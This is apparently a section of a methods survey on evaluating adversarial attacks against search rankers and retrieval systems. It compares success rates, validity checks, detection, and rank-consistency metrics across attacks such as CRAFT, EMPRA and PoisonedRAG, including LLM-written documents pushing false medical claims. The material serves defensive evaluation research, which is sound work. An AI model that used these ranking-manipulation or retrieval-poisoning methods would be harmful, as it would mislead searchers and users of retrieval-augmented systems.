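A rise in rank is weak evidence of a successful attack when the document starts near the bottom of the list. If an edit moved a document to a random position in a list of 1,000, a document starting at position r would rise with probability (r − 1)/1,000. For the last five documents, the average probability is 99.7%. The table compares this with published results for those documents on 200 MS MARCO queries. PRADA swaps words, Brittle-BERT and PAT insert short strings, IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT insert sentences, and AttChain rewrites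 longer stretches of text. The researchers who published these results also developed CRAFT, shown here in its Llama version.

| Attack on the last five documents | Any rise | Top 50 | Top 10 | Average boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 74.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.5 |
| PAT | 80.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 79.6 |
| Brittle-BERT | 99.7% | 23.4% | 4.2% | 744.5 |
| IDEM | 99.8% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 780.8 |
| EMPRA | 99.3% | 40.8% | 10.7% | 828.5 |
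| AttChain | 99.8% | 42.4% | 12.2% | 855.2 |
| CRAFT | 100.0% | 70.5% | 22.2% | 940.5 |
| Random position (calculated) | 99.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 497.5 |

The loosest condition counts an attack as a success if the document rises in the ranking at all. By that condition, five attacks have success rates within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and random placement does as well as they do. The same five differ by a factor of five in how often they move a document into the top ten. PRADA succeeds 74.3% of the time by the loosest condition, but its documents end up at position 922 on average, and none reaches the top 50.

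For documents that start at positions 51 to 100, random placement would produce a rise only 7.5% of the time, so the any-rise rate is more informative there. It still can't separate the best attacks, since EMPRA and CRAFT both score 99.4%. PAT raises 46.8% of these documents but has an average boost of −3.3, so the documents that fall lose more places in total than the others gain. A document at position 75 can rise by at most 74 places but fall by 925, so a few large falls can cancel many small rises.

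Average boosts are also hard to compare across rankers, because the same document can start at a different position on each. CRAFT selected its target documents by their positions on the main reranker. For the group from positions 51 to 100, the average boost was 59.7 on that reranker and 113.5 on another, DistilRoBERTa. Some of these documents started below position 100 on DistilRoBERTa and had further to climb, so the larger boost doesn't mean that DistilRoBERTa was easier to attack. The share that reached the top ten was slightly lower on DistilRoBERTa, 43.1% against 44.5%.

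The two papers also report very different results for EMPRA on the same reranker. *EMPRA* reports that the attack moved 74.3% to 95.6% of target documents from positions 51 to 100 into the top ten, depending on which other ranking model helped choose the edits. *Led to Mislead* reports 43.5% for targets from the same positions. The any-rise rate is above 99% in both papers, so it doesn't show this difference.

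The choice of test queries may be part of the explanation. While preparing training data for CRAFT, the researchers found no sufficiently strong edit for 125 of 1,000 queries. These queries are probably harder, and all 125 went into the 200-query test set, so they make up 62.5% of the test set but only 12.5% of the original sample. EMPRA moved about 78% of the same kind of target into the top ten on the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, which were not selected this way.

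### When is an edit valid?

A rise in rank is not always a mistake by the ranker. If a site owner adds a clear answer to a page, the page becomes more relevant and should move up. An edit may also damage the page, either by losing the attacker's message or by making it obvious to any reader that something is wrong. Testers therefore need to decide which edits are valid, and they use several different conditions to do so.

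Relevance is the hardest to check, since somebody has to judge the edited document again. To avoid this, Bigdeli and colleagues required that the sentences in CRAFT's training data neither answer the query nor contain it. This makes an edit less likely to improve the document, but a sentence can be useful to a reader without directly answering the query.

Many researchers require that the edited document keep the meaning of the original. Liu and colleagues built this into their definition of success, which demands both a rise and a similarity score of at least some threshold ε. The rates they report, however, count only rises, and they assess how natural the edits are in a separate step. Other researchers likewise publish one number for success and another for validity. What a defender needs is the share of attempts that meet both conditions:

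$$\text{valid ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts that succeed and are valid}}{\text{attempts}}$$

The joint success rate is the share of all attempted edits that both succeed and are valid. Dividing the number of such edits by the number of valid edits gives a conditional success rate, which can be high even if very few edits are valid. If a paper reports only the success rate a and the share of valid edits v, the joint rate is between a + v − 1 and the smaller of a and v. For example, if 90% of edits succeed and 80% are valid, between 70% and 80% are both.

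An attack's success rate can fall sharply if its edited documents must also pass as well-formed text. In *Led to Mislead*, Brittle-BERT raised the rank of 88.0% of documents across both groups of targets, but only 4% of its edited documents passed a detector that looks for badly formed text, so at most 4% met both conditions.

The help-defeat experiments give similar bounds. Language models wrote documents meant to make false medical claims for 22 health questions from TREC 2020. Bigdeli and colleagues then asked GPT-4o whether each document took the intended false position and whether it looked adversarial. For a DeepSeek model's documents, the help-defeat rate was above 94.9% on all four rankers, but only 31.1% of the documents took the intended position. The others may have ranked high while giving correct advice. The table shows the joint rates these figures allow if both averages weight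 every document equally.

| Documents for TREC 2020 | Help-defeat rate | Validity condition | Share valid | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, main attack | above 94.9% | intended position | 31.1% | 26.0% to 31.1% |
| GPT-4o, main attack | 96.4% | intended position | 67.9% | 64.3% to 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, main attack | 96.4% | not detected | 82.9% | 79.3% to 82.9% |
| GPT-4o, simpler attack | 99.2% | not detected | below 50% | below 50% |

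All three GPT-4o rows use the same ranker. The simpler attack is stronger by help-defeat rate alone, but the main attack is stronger by at least 29 points if only undetected documents count. These numbers depend on GPT-4o's judgements, including judgements of documents it wrote itself, so a check by people or a different model would be useful.

A validity condition can make an attacker's task harder or easier. When Liu and colleagues removed the naturalness terms from their attack, its success at the 100% level rose from 48.6% to 55.8%. Xing and colleagues' attack, however, did better when it aimed for both rank and readability, putting products at position 3.69 on average, than when it aimed for rank alone, which put them at 5.01. They suspect that the readability goal kept the search from jumping between very different candidates. An attack that ignores readability therefore doesn't necessarily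 give the upper limit of what an attacker can do.

Anyone computing the success rate also has to decide how to count attempts that use too many steps and cases where a language-model ranker returns an unusable list.

### Can automatic similarity scores be trusted?

A similarity score compares the edited document with the original, and a score near 1 is supposed to mean that little has changed. Bigdeli and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches each piece of one text with the closest piece of the other, taking context into account. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the words w₁ to w_N the probabilities P, it is

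$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower values normally mean more fluent text. The acceptability score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish well-formed sentences from badly formed ones. The similarity column in the table covers documents from positions 51 to 100, and the other two columns cover all targets.

| Text | Similarity | Perplexity | Acceptability |
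|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | – | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 0.9 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 0.9 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 0.9 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 0.9 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 0.9 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 0.8 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 0.9 | 42.5 | 0.8 |

Similarity alone is clearly not enough. Brittle-BERT has the same similarity score as CRAFT, but its text is the worst in the table on the other two measures. AttChain has the lowest similarity, but its text reads better than Brittle-BERT's and has slightly fewer grammar errors than the originals.

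BERTScore can stay high after an insertion because most of the original text is still there. For example, an attacker might add the word "not" to a 60-word document in which nothing matches it. In a simplified version of BERTScore that ignores context, all 60 original words find a perfect match and so do 60 of the 61 words in the new version. The score is therefore 0.99, even though the insertion may have reversed the document's meaning. A high score can't establish that the meaning is intact, and a careful rewrite that preserves the meaning may score low.

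Scores from different similarity measures aren't interchangeable either. Karmakar and colleagues turned each document into a vector with a sentence encoder and compared the vectors. The average PRADA edit would fail a threshold of 0.9 on their measure, but PRADA's average BERTScore in the table rounds to 0.9.

Perplexity identifies the worst text, but it can also rate manipulated text as natural. EMPRA's documents have lower perplexity than the unedited originals, yet their acceptability scores are lower and a spam filter flagged them more often. Acceptability scores can also be too high. In one example from *Led to Mislead*, IDEM inserted a short, repetitive phrase into a page about taxes, and the score rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

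Lists of suspicious words are even less reliable. Xing and colleagues measured how often inserted text contained obvious promotional terms. For cameras ranked by Llama-3.1-8B, an older attack called STS looked harder to spot than their own, with a ratio of 0.1 compared with 0.5. Yet the STS text had a perplexity of 112.9, compared with 15.5 for theirs, and was so obviously unnatural that they left STS out of their test with human readers.

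### Spam filters and human readers

Detection is a more direct test than similarity, as long as the tester also runs the detector on unedited documents. Bigdeli and colleagues limited their spam filter to thresholds that didn't flag too many originals. In a sample of 100 documents, the filter flagged documents edited by CRAFT about as often as the originals, but it flagged those edited by EMPRA and AttChain much more often.

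A search engine can also use a document's rise in rank as a warning sign. Liu and colleagues simulated one that treats documents as abnormal if they climb more than 20 places, then retrains its ranker to push them down. After four rounds, the baseline attack's success rate at the 50% level had fallen from 94.9% to 50.1%, and none of its documents reached the top ten. The rate for their own attack, which could adapt between rounds, fell from 100% to 80.5%. A success rate measured once, on a ranker that never changes, may therefore overstate the success an attacker could sustain.

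Checking documents one by one can miss patterns across a collection. Xing and colleagues noticed that their attack sometimes added nearly the same phrase to different products. Each phrase looked harmless in its own listing, but a search for duplicates across listings could expose the attack.

Human judgement is the best evidence of whether readers would notice an edit, but it is expensive, so samples tend to be small. For *EMPRA*, annotators judged whether documents looked normal and rated their fluency, using 32 target documents. If half of 32 documents look normal, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

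The question readers are asked also matters. Xing and colleagues showed people texts from two attacks side by side and asked which seemed more manipulated. Readers found the newer attack's text less suspicious. This comparison shows which attack is better hidden, but not whether a shopper who saw only the edited listing would notice anything. Testing that would require mixing edited and unedited listings and measuring how often readers can tell them apart.

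## How much does the ranked list change?

An attack success rate covers only the documents the attacker edited. Measures of rank consistency cover the whole list and differ mainly in how heavily they weight changes near the top.

### Top change and Jaccard@K

Top change is 1 if a different document comes first after the attack and 0 otherwise. Its average over many queries is the share of queries with a new first result. In the ten-document example, top change is 1 for system X and 0 for Y and Z.

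Jaccard@K compares the sets of documents in the first K positions. If A is the set before the attack and B the set after it,

$$\text{Jaccard@}K = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In system X, the top three change from d1, d2 and d3 to d10, d1 and d2. The two sets share two of their four distinct documents, so Jaccard@3 is 0.5. Jaccard@3 is 1 for Y and Z. The score falls faster than the share of documents that stay. If nine of the top ten (90%) remain, Jaccard@10 is 9/11, or 0.82.

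The score doesn't depend on the order within the first K positions, and the choice of K can change which system looks best. At K = 7, X and Y both score 0.75 and Z scores 0.56, so Z drops from a perfect score to the lowest of the three.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau uses every pair of documents in the list. A pair is discordant if its two documents swap their relative order. With D discordant pairs among n documents and no ties,

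$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4D}{n(n-1)}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical lists, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for a random shuffle. Ten documents form 45 pairs, and D is the number of discordant pairs. In system X, d10 overtakes nine documents, so D is 9 and tau is 0.60. In Y, three edited documents overtake d7, so D is 3 and tau is 0.87. In Z, the three edited documents overtake both d6 and d7, which makes six discordant pairs, and reverse their own order, which makes three more. Tau is again 0.60, even though X puts an edited document first and Z leaves the first five results unchanged.

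The problem gets worse in longer lists. Moving the last document to first place makes n − 1 pairs discordant, so tau is 1 − 4/n. That is 0.96 for a list of 100 and 0.996 for a list of 1,000. If the ranker is pointwise and the attacker edits only one document, tau can't fall any lower, so every such ranker scores between 0.96 and 1 on lists of 100. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* criticises a training loss that compares the distribution of scores before and after an attack for the same reason, because a document can jump from the bottom to the top while the list as a whole barely changes.

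It is also useful to calculate tau over only the unedited documents, because this shows whether the edited text changed their order relative to one another. For X, Y and Z, tau over the seven unedited documents is 1, as it always is for a pointwise ranker. It could be lower for a listwise or setwise ranker.

Some papers instead report Kendall's tau distance, the share of discordant pairs. A lower distance is better, and a tau of 0.60 corresponds to a distance of 0.20.

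### Rank-biased overlap

Goren and colleagues wanted swaps near the top to count for more, so they also used rank-biased overlap, or RBO, which they take from a 2010 paper by Webber, Moffat and Zobel. Let A_d be the number of documents that the first d positions of both lists have in common, divided by d. Then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and can be thought of as the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. The reader then looks at 1/(1 − p) results on average, which is 3.3 for p = 0.7, the value Goren and colleagues chose, and 10 for p = 0.9. Depths beyond ten carry 2.8% of the weight when p = 0.7 and 35% when p = 0.9.

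Real lists end, so the tester must decide how to handle the rest of the sum. If both lists contain the same n documents, the overlap is complete from depth n onwards, and the terms beyond depth n add up to pⁿ. If the tester stops at depth n, even identical lists score only 1 − pⁿ, or 0.83 for five documents at p = 0.7. RBO values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same p and treat the end of the list the same way.

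With the remaining terms included and p = 0.7, system X scores 0.49 and system Z scores 0.97. Moving the last of 100 documents to first place gives an RBO of 0.48 but a tau of 0.96.

### How far the documents move

A more direct approach is to measure how many places each document moves. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training* reports a measure called location square deviation, which it describes as the average deviation between the documents' positions in the two lists. It credits the measure to Sun, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Reorder and then Parse, Fast and Accurate Discontinuous Constituency Parsing*, a paper about parsing sentences. The ranking paper gives no formula, and the name suggests squared differences while the description doesn't mention them. With rᵢ and rᵢ′ as the positions of document i before and after the attack, there are two natural readings:

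$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i - r_i'| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - r_i')^2$$

Neither reading explains the published numbers without further assumptions. The paper reports a deviation of 32.3% for an undefended BERT ranker on lists of 100 documents. Nine documents in each list were edited, one from each block of ten between positions 11 and 100. Even if each of the nine started at the bottom of its block and all of them jumped to the top nine positions, the average document would have moved only 9.9 places. The published percentage might be an average over only the nine edited documents. Until somebody confirms the formula, these figures are best used only to compare models within that paper.

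The squared version is related to Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6m/(n² − 1), where m is the mean squared move and n is the number of ranked items. Spearman's correlation is 0.45 for X, 0.93 for Y and 0.77 for Z. It separates X from Z because squaring makes d10's nine-place jump count heavily. But it still gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between ninth and tenth.

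A document's normalised rank is its position divided by the length of the list, so the change is (rᵢ − rᵢ′)/n. Document d10 moves up by 90% of the list in X, 10% in Y and 40% in Z. Researchers usually average this change over only the edited documents, because when one document moves up, others move down, and the average over the whole list is always zero. Normalising makes it easier to compare lists of different lengths, but differences near the top almost disappear. In a list of 1,000, first and fiftieth place are only 4.9 percentage points apart, though most readers would see only the document in first place.

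| Measure | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top change | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard@3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard@7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average move, in places | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Average squared move | 9.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Average gain of edited documents, normalised | 23% | 10% | 20% |

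System Y is the most consistent by nearly every measure, although it had the highest success rate when any rise counted as a success.

### Regularisation and the student competition

Goren and colleagues asked what makes some rankers more consistent than others. Their smallest-change definitions don't compare rankers under the same edit, so they added a definition of stability. If an edit changes a document's feature vector d by v, a ranker is stable at level L when

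$$|f(d+v) - f(d)| \le L\,\lVert v\rVert$$

A linear ranker with weights w and constant b scores a document d as w·d + b. The edit v changes the score by w·v, which can't exceed ‖w‖‖v‖, so the ranker is stable at level ‖w‖. If two documents change at once, by v₁ and v₂, the gap between their scores changes by at most ‖w‖‖v₂ − v₁‖, so identical edits leave the gap unchanged.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, which makes ‖w‖ smaller. Goren and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, stronger regularisation makes the rankings of a linear model more robust.

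Regularisation makes a ranker harder to attack only if it shrinks the effect of edits more than it shrinks the gaps between document scores. If we halve every weight, each edit moves a score half as far, but the gaps also halve, so the ranker is exactly as easy to attack as before. RankSVM, a linear ranker, has a training loss that penalises gaps smaller than 1 between the two documents in a training pair. This discourages uniform shrinking but doesn't rule it out, so the theory needs support from experiments.

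The researchers used the student competition and trained RankSVM at 189 regularisation settings. For each version, they compared its ranking of a query's documents in one round with its ranking of the revised documents in the next. Each list had only about five documents.

Versions with larger weights tended to produce less consistent rankings. Among the 71 versions with ‖w‖ below 15, the Pearson correlation between ‖w‖ and tau distance was 0.89. The correlation was −0.84 for RBO, where higher values mean more consistency, and 0.57 for top change, which depends on a single position. The researchers excluded the other versions because too many of them had norms slightly above 15. With those included, the Pearson correlation for tau distance was still 0.81, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was 0.33, so the relationship looks much less regular across the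 full range.

Goren and colleagues then conjectured that any ranker with lower variance, or less dependence on the particular training sample, will give more robust rankings. They tested this on LambdaMART, a nonlinear model built from decision trees. Versions with more trees and more leaves were less consistent, which fits the conjecture. They also compared LambdaMART with RankSVM, which generally has lower variance.

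| Measure on the competition data | LambdaMART | RankSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Top change | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| Kendall's tau distance | 0.343 | 0.264 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.613 | 0.703 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

RankSVM was more consistent by all three measures, and the small difference in nDCG was not statistically significant. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LambdaMART, because the competition's ranker was also based on LambdaMART and the students revised their documents in response to its rankings.

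None of these measures accounts for the size of the edits. A swap after a tiny edit is stronger evidence of weakness than a swap after a complete rewrite, so Goren and colleagues also gave each discordant pair a weight of 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the size of the edits. In one version, δ is ‖v₂ − v₁‖, as in the bound for linear rankers. The weighted totals were 1.399 for LambdaMART and 1.008 for RankSVM, so the order of the two rankers stayed the same. The total has no upper limit and can grow with the length of the list, which makes it hard to compare across datasets.

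### Neural and classical rankers on the same data

Later work extended the competition test to neural models. *Robust Information Retrieval*, a conference tutorial by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), includes a slide that orders eight rankers from most to least vulnerable by top change and tau distance: DSSM, BERT, Conv-KNRM, ColBERT, RankSVM, DRMM, QL and BM25. The first four are neural and the last two are classical formulas, so the slide looks like strong evidence that neural rankers are less consistent.

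The slide credits a study by Wu and colleagues, and its dataset, measures and models match those in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, the source of the typo results discussed earlier. The slide omits Prank, Duet and LambdaMART. LambdaMART, which isn't neural, was the least stable of all eleven models, while DRMM, which is neural, was more stable than RankSVM, which isn't. Older models were therefore not consistently more robust than neural ones. The results fit the variance conjecture somewhat better, since BM25 and QL learn very little from training data and LambdaMART learns a lot.

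The slide also ranks the models in a single order for both measures and gives no values, so a reader can't tell whether top change and tau agreed on every pair of models, or how close neighbouring models were.

DSSM heads the list of vulnerable models, but its accuracy fell the least in the typo test. A model whose accuracy hardly falls under one kind of edit may still reorder its results heavily under another.

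### Queries with the same meaning

Consistency can also be measured without an attacker. *Towards Robustness Analysis of E-Commerce Ranking System* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a large online shop and called its ranking robust if two queries with the same meaning returned the same results. The searches "purple dress for women" and "women purple dress" shared no products in their top three results. The researchers paired real searches that differed only in details such as word endings and word order, which gave them over 26 million pairs.

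Kendall's tau has two drawbacks as a measure of how much a ranked list changes. It gives the same score, 0.67, whether the first two or the last two of four items swap places. It also has no obvious way to handle items that appear in only one list. If we compare the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 5, 6 on their shared items alone, tau is 1.00, the same as for identical lists.

A variant called τ_AP deals with the first complaint. For the item at each position i after the first, let C(i) be the number of items above it that also stand above it in the reference list. Then

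$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

One could deal with the second complaint by adding each list's missing items to its end. Wang and colleagues rejected using τ_AP with this fix because of a worked example. They compared 1, 2, 3, 4 first with 1, 2, 4, 3 and then with 1, 2, 5, 6, and reported a τ_AP of 0.33 both times, although the first pair is clearly more alike. But the formula gives 0.78 for the first pair and 0.64 for the second, so the example doesn't count against τ_AP. Both values come out as 0.33 if we treat the item numbers as scores, so that larger numbers rank higher, which turns the lists upside down.

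Their own metric, the ranking distance score, uses the same discount as nDCG. An item at position p₁ in one list and p₂ in the other adds

$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(p_1+1)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(p_2+1)}\right|$$

If an item appears in only one list, at position p of N, it adds 1/log₂(p + 1) plus a penalty of 1 − 1/log₂(N + 1). The total is then scaled to run from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no items in common. Before scaling, the ten-document example gives 1.42 for X, 0.09 for Y and 0.20 for Z, so the score clearly separates X from Z.

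The paper doesn't state how it scales the total, so anyone who wants to reuse the metric would have to work that out first. It reports similarities of 0.95 and 0.38 for the pairs in the worked example, but dividing by the score of two completely different lists, which seems the natural choice, gives 0.99 and 0.57.

The shop's results varied widely. In a sample of 1,000 query pairs, 57.7% had a distance between 0.8 and 1, and 0.5% had a distance below 0.2. Averaging each product's position over five months of rankings lowered the share between 0.8 and 1 to 47.1% and raised the share below 0.2 to 2.2%.

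How bad this is depends on whether the paired queries mean the same thing. The researchers asked 50 people whether they would expect the same results from each of 50 pairs, and about 80% of the participants said yes to 80% of the pairs. Some of the other pairs probably deserve different results. The matching rule would pair "motor skate" with "skate motor" because they contain the same words, but the paper gives them as an example of queries with different meanings. Adding "the" to "heels" changed the results completely, but a shopper who types "the heels" may be looking for a book or film with that title.

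### Lists that are only partly visible

Shops and search engines usually show only the first N results, so an outsider can't compute Kendall's tau on the full list. Zhou, Wang and colleagues faced this problem in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, where an attacker of an image search system changes the query image so that k chosen products appear in a particular order. They use short-range ranking correlation to measure how close the visible list comes to that order. Each pair of chosen products scores +1 if both are visible and in the wanted order, and −1 if they are reversed or either is missing. The correlation is the average over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and it equals tau when the whole list is visible.

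The penalty for missing products is essential. In one test on product photographs, the researchers turned off the part of the attack that keeps the chosen products near the top. The five products were then almost perfectly in the wanted order, with a tau of 0.93, but their average rank was about 974, too far down the list for shoppers to see.

A high correlation here means the attacker succeeded, because the reference is the order the attacker wants. To measure consistency instead, we can use the original order as the reference. Suppose only five results are visible in the ten-document example, and we track the original top five. In system X, d5 drops out of the visible results, so its four pairs score −1. The other six pairs score +1, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The correlation is 1 for systems Y and Z.

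This penalizes a missing product as much as a reversed one, even if the missing product has only slipped from the last visible position to the one just below it. If two products disappear, their pair also counts as wrong, although they may still be in the right order further down.

### Can a consistent ranking still be bad?

A program that sorts documents alphabetically by file name would get a perfect score on every measure in this section, as long as the attacker can't rename the files, but it would be useless as a search engine. High consistency is therefore evidence of robustness only if the ranker also does well on clean inputs.

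The measures can also penalise a ranker for correct changes. If an edit makes d10 more relevant, tau and RBO fall when the ranker rightly moves it up. This problem is especially likely in the competition data because the students could rewrite their documents between rounds, and some revisions may have changed how relevant a page was. Part of the difference between LambdaMART and RankSVM could come from justified changes, and the consistency scores can't show how much. The problem is less likely with attacks that swap a few words for synonyms, since they are meant to leave relevance unchanged.

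Consistency measures need no relevance labels, which matters when nobody could have judged the products for 26 million pairs of shopping queries. Even where labels exist, these measures also detect when unlabelled documents move. Wang and colleagues argue that if two queries mean the same but return different lists, at least one list probably departs from the ideal order. This is true if there is only one ideal order. But when dozens of purple dresses would suit a shopper equally well, two quite different lists can both be good, and the researchers accept that the inconsistency they measured isn't necessarily an error.

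## How do the strength and variety of the attacks change the score?

Robust accuracy, attack success rate and rank consistency depend on the attack as well as the model. A failed attack shows only that this search found no harmful edit, and a better search might have found one. The measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve under the same rules, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. Only a proof that covers every permitted change can rule out a more successful attack.

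The same attack can score half as high under a different test setup. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, re-tested several attacks on systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. One of them, PoisonedRAG, had a success rate of 97% in its original paper but 48.2% in Qian's test. The original test inserted five documents per query and counted any answer that contained the attacker's text. Qian inserted one document and used a language model to judge whether the answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The corpus and the target answers also differed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

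### How much may the attacker change?

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, studied systems that work out where a camera is by finding the most similar photograph in a database of known places. The attacker could change only the query photograph, and could change each pixel only up to a set limit. The researchers report Recall@1, which in image retrieval usually means the share of queries for which the top result is correct. When the limit was 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, two undefended models scored at most 0.2% on four benchmarks.

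The comparison between defences also depends on the limit. Kira and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with their own method, ARAFT, which also keeps the model's output for an attacked image close to the original model's output for the clean one. The two defences had about the same robust Recall@1 at a limit of 2/255, but plain adversarial training was 6 to 9 points ahead at 4/255. ARAFT's clean Recall@1, which doesn't depend on the attack, was about ten points higher. Testing only at 2/255 would therefore make ARAFT the obvious choice and miss its lower robustness at 4/255. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit shows both results.

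### How long may the attacker search?

The other part of the edit budget is search effort. Tamber and colleagues edited characters and words in irrelevant passages to make a dense retriever rank them first. In their main experiments, the search kept the 16 best versions of a passage found so far, made 16 variants of each and scored all 256, repeating this for up to 512 steps. They also tried a smaller search, with 8 versions, 8 variants of each and up to 128 steps.

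| Retriever | Success rate, small search | Success rate, large search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained on character and word edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks under the small search, but it prevents only 22% under the large one. The large search can score up to 131,072 candidates per passage, 16 times as many as the small one. A site owner who has to test every change on a live search engine could hardly test that many, so the small search may be closer to some real attacks. The result from the small search is still weak evidence of robustness, because most of the protection disappears when the attacker has more computing power.

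### Five attacks on text rankers

The main experiments covered a dense retriever with 8.8 million passages to search and a pointwise reranker with 100 candidates per query. Tamber and colleagues attacked each model in five ways:

- Character and word edits insert, delete, duplicate or swap characters or words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacement tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, would raise the score most.
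- Language-model swaps use a separate language model to suggest replacements that fit the context.
- Query injection inserts the query into an irrelevant passage.
- Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage.

Sentence injection succeeds if the passage's score rises at all. The other four attacks succeed only if an irrelevant passage reaches first place, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with sentence injection's.

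The researchers trained separate models on character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, injected text and paraphrases. They trained another model on small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, a method called PGD. Combined training uses all of these except paraphrases. The table gives success rates at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in brackets. Clean accuracy is the average nDCG@10 over 12 test sets, multiplied by 100.

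| Model and training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Query injection | Sentence injection | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, none | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) | 4.31% | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, character and word edits | 94.8% (161) | 100% (20.3) | 100% (38.5) | 3.48% | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Retriever, gradient-guided swaps | 99.7% (66.4) | 100% (18.4) | 100% (35.2) | 3.74% | 30.2% | 56.8 |
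| Retriever, PGD | 98.6% (80.2) | 100% (17.4) | 100% (36.2) | 3.99% | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Retriever, injection | 99.3% (63.8) | 100% (16.0) | 100% (33.9) | 1.70% | 10.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, paraphrases | 99.7% (62.0) | 100% (16.1) | 100% (34.1) | 3.88% | 29.6% | 57.3 |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24.2) | 100% (44.0) | 1.28% | 10.4% | 57.7 |
| Reranker, none | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 3.08% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
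| Reranker, character and word edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 3.05% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Reranker, gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 2.96% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Reranker, PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76.2) | 94.9% (90.9) | 3.29% | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Reranker, injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52.4) | 95.9% (82.5) | 0.03% | 0.20% | 61.9 |
| Reranker, paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55.4) | 94.5% (87.5) | 2.57% | 21.1% | 62.3 |
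| Reranker, combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.03% | 0.32% | 62.4 |

Gradient-guided swaps succeed every time on every retriever, so the models have to be compared by another measure, such as the number of steps the attack needs. The average is 16.2 steps without adversarial training and 24.2 with combined training. Tamber and colleagues warn against reading the high success rates as proof that training doesn't work. That is fair if extra edits hurt the attacker, for instance by making the text look like spam, but eight more swaps make little difference to an attacker who doesn't care how the passage reads.

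Protection against one attack often doesn't carry over to another. Training the reranker on injected text cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.20%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. The average number of steps these swaps needed also fell from 61.8 to 52.4, and to 48.2 and 50.6 at two other training strengths, so the training probably did make the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them. A test that used only injection attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved.

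### What does an average number of steps mean?

It is unclear whether the average step counts that Tamber and colleagues published include failed attacks. They record an attack that doesn't succeed within 512 steps as 512, but they also describe the averages as covering successful attacks only. One reranker, trained at high strength on character and word edits, has a success rate of 30.2% and an average of 450 steps. If that average counts failures as 512, the successful attacks took about 307 steps on average. If it leaves failures out, the successful attacks took 450 on average, which would mean that most succeeded shortly before the limit. It seems more plausible that the averages include failures.

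On that reading, the average combines two quantities. With success rate a, an average of s steps among successful attacks and a limit of L steps, it is

$$a\,s + (1-a)\,L$$

Under gradient-guided swaps, attacks average 178 steps on the reranker trained on those swaps and 151 on the one given combined training. Most of this gap comes from failed attacks, which are counted at the step limit and make up 11.7% of attempts on the first model and 5.5% on the second. Successful attacks take almost equally long on both models, since solving for s, their average length, gives about 134 steps for the first and 130 for the second. If the limit were 1,024 steps and the extra time produced no new successes, the gap would grow from 27 steps to about 59.

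The 512 steps recorded for a failed attack are also only a minimum, because the attack might have needed 600 steps or 60,000 to succeed. The median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. A curve of the success rate after 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps would be better still, since readers could pick the limit that suits their setting.

Step counts also can't be compared directly between attacks. A step can alter one character or replace a whole token, so 16.2 token swaps may disturb a passage at least as much as 62.7 character and word edits.

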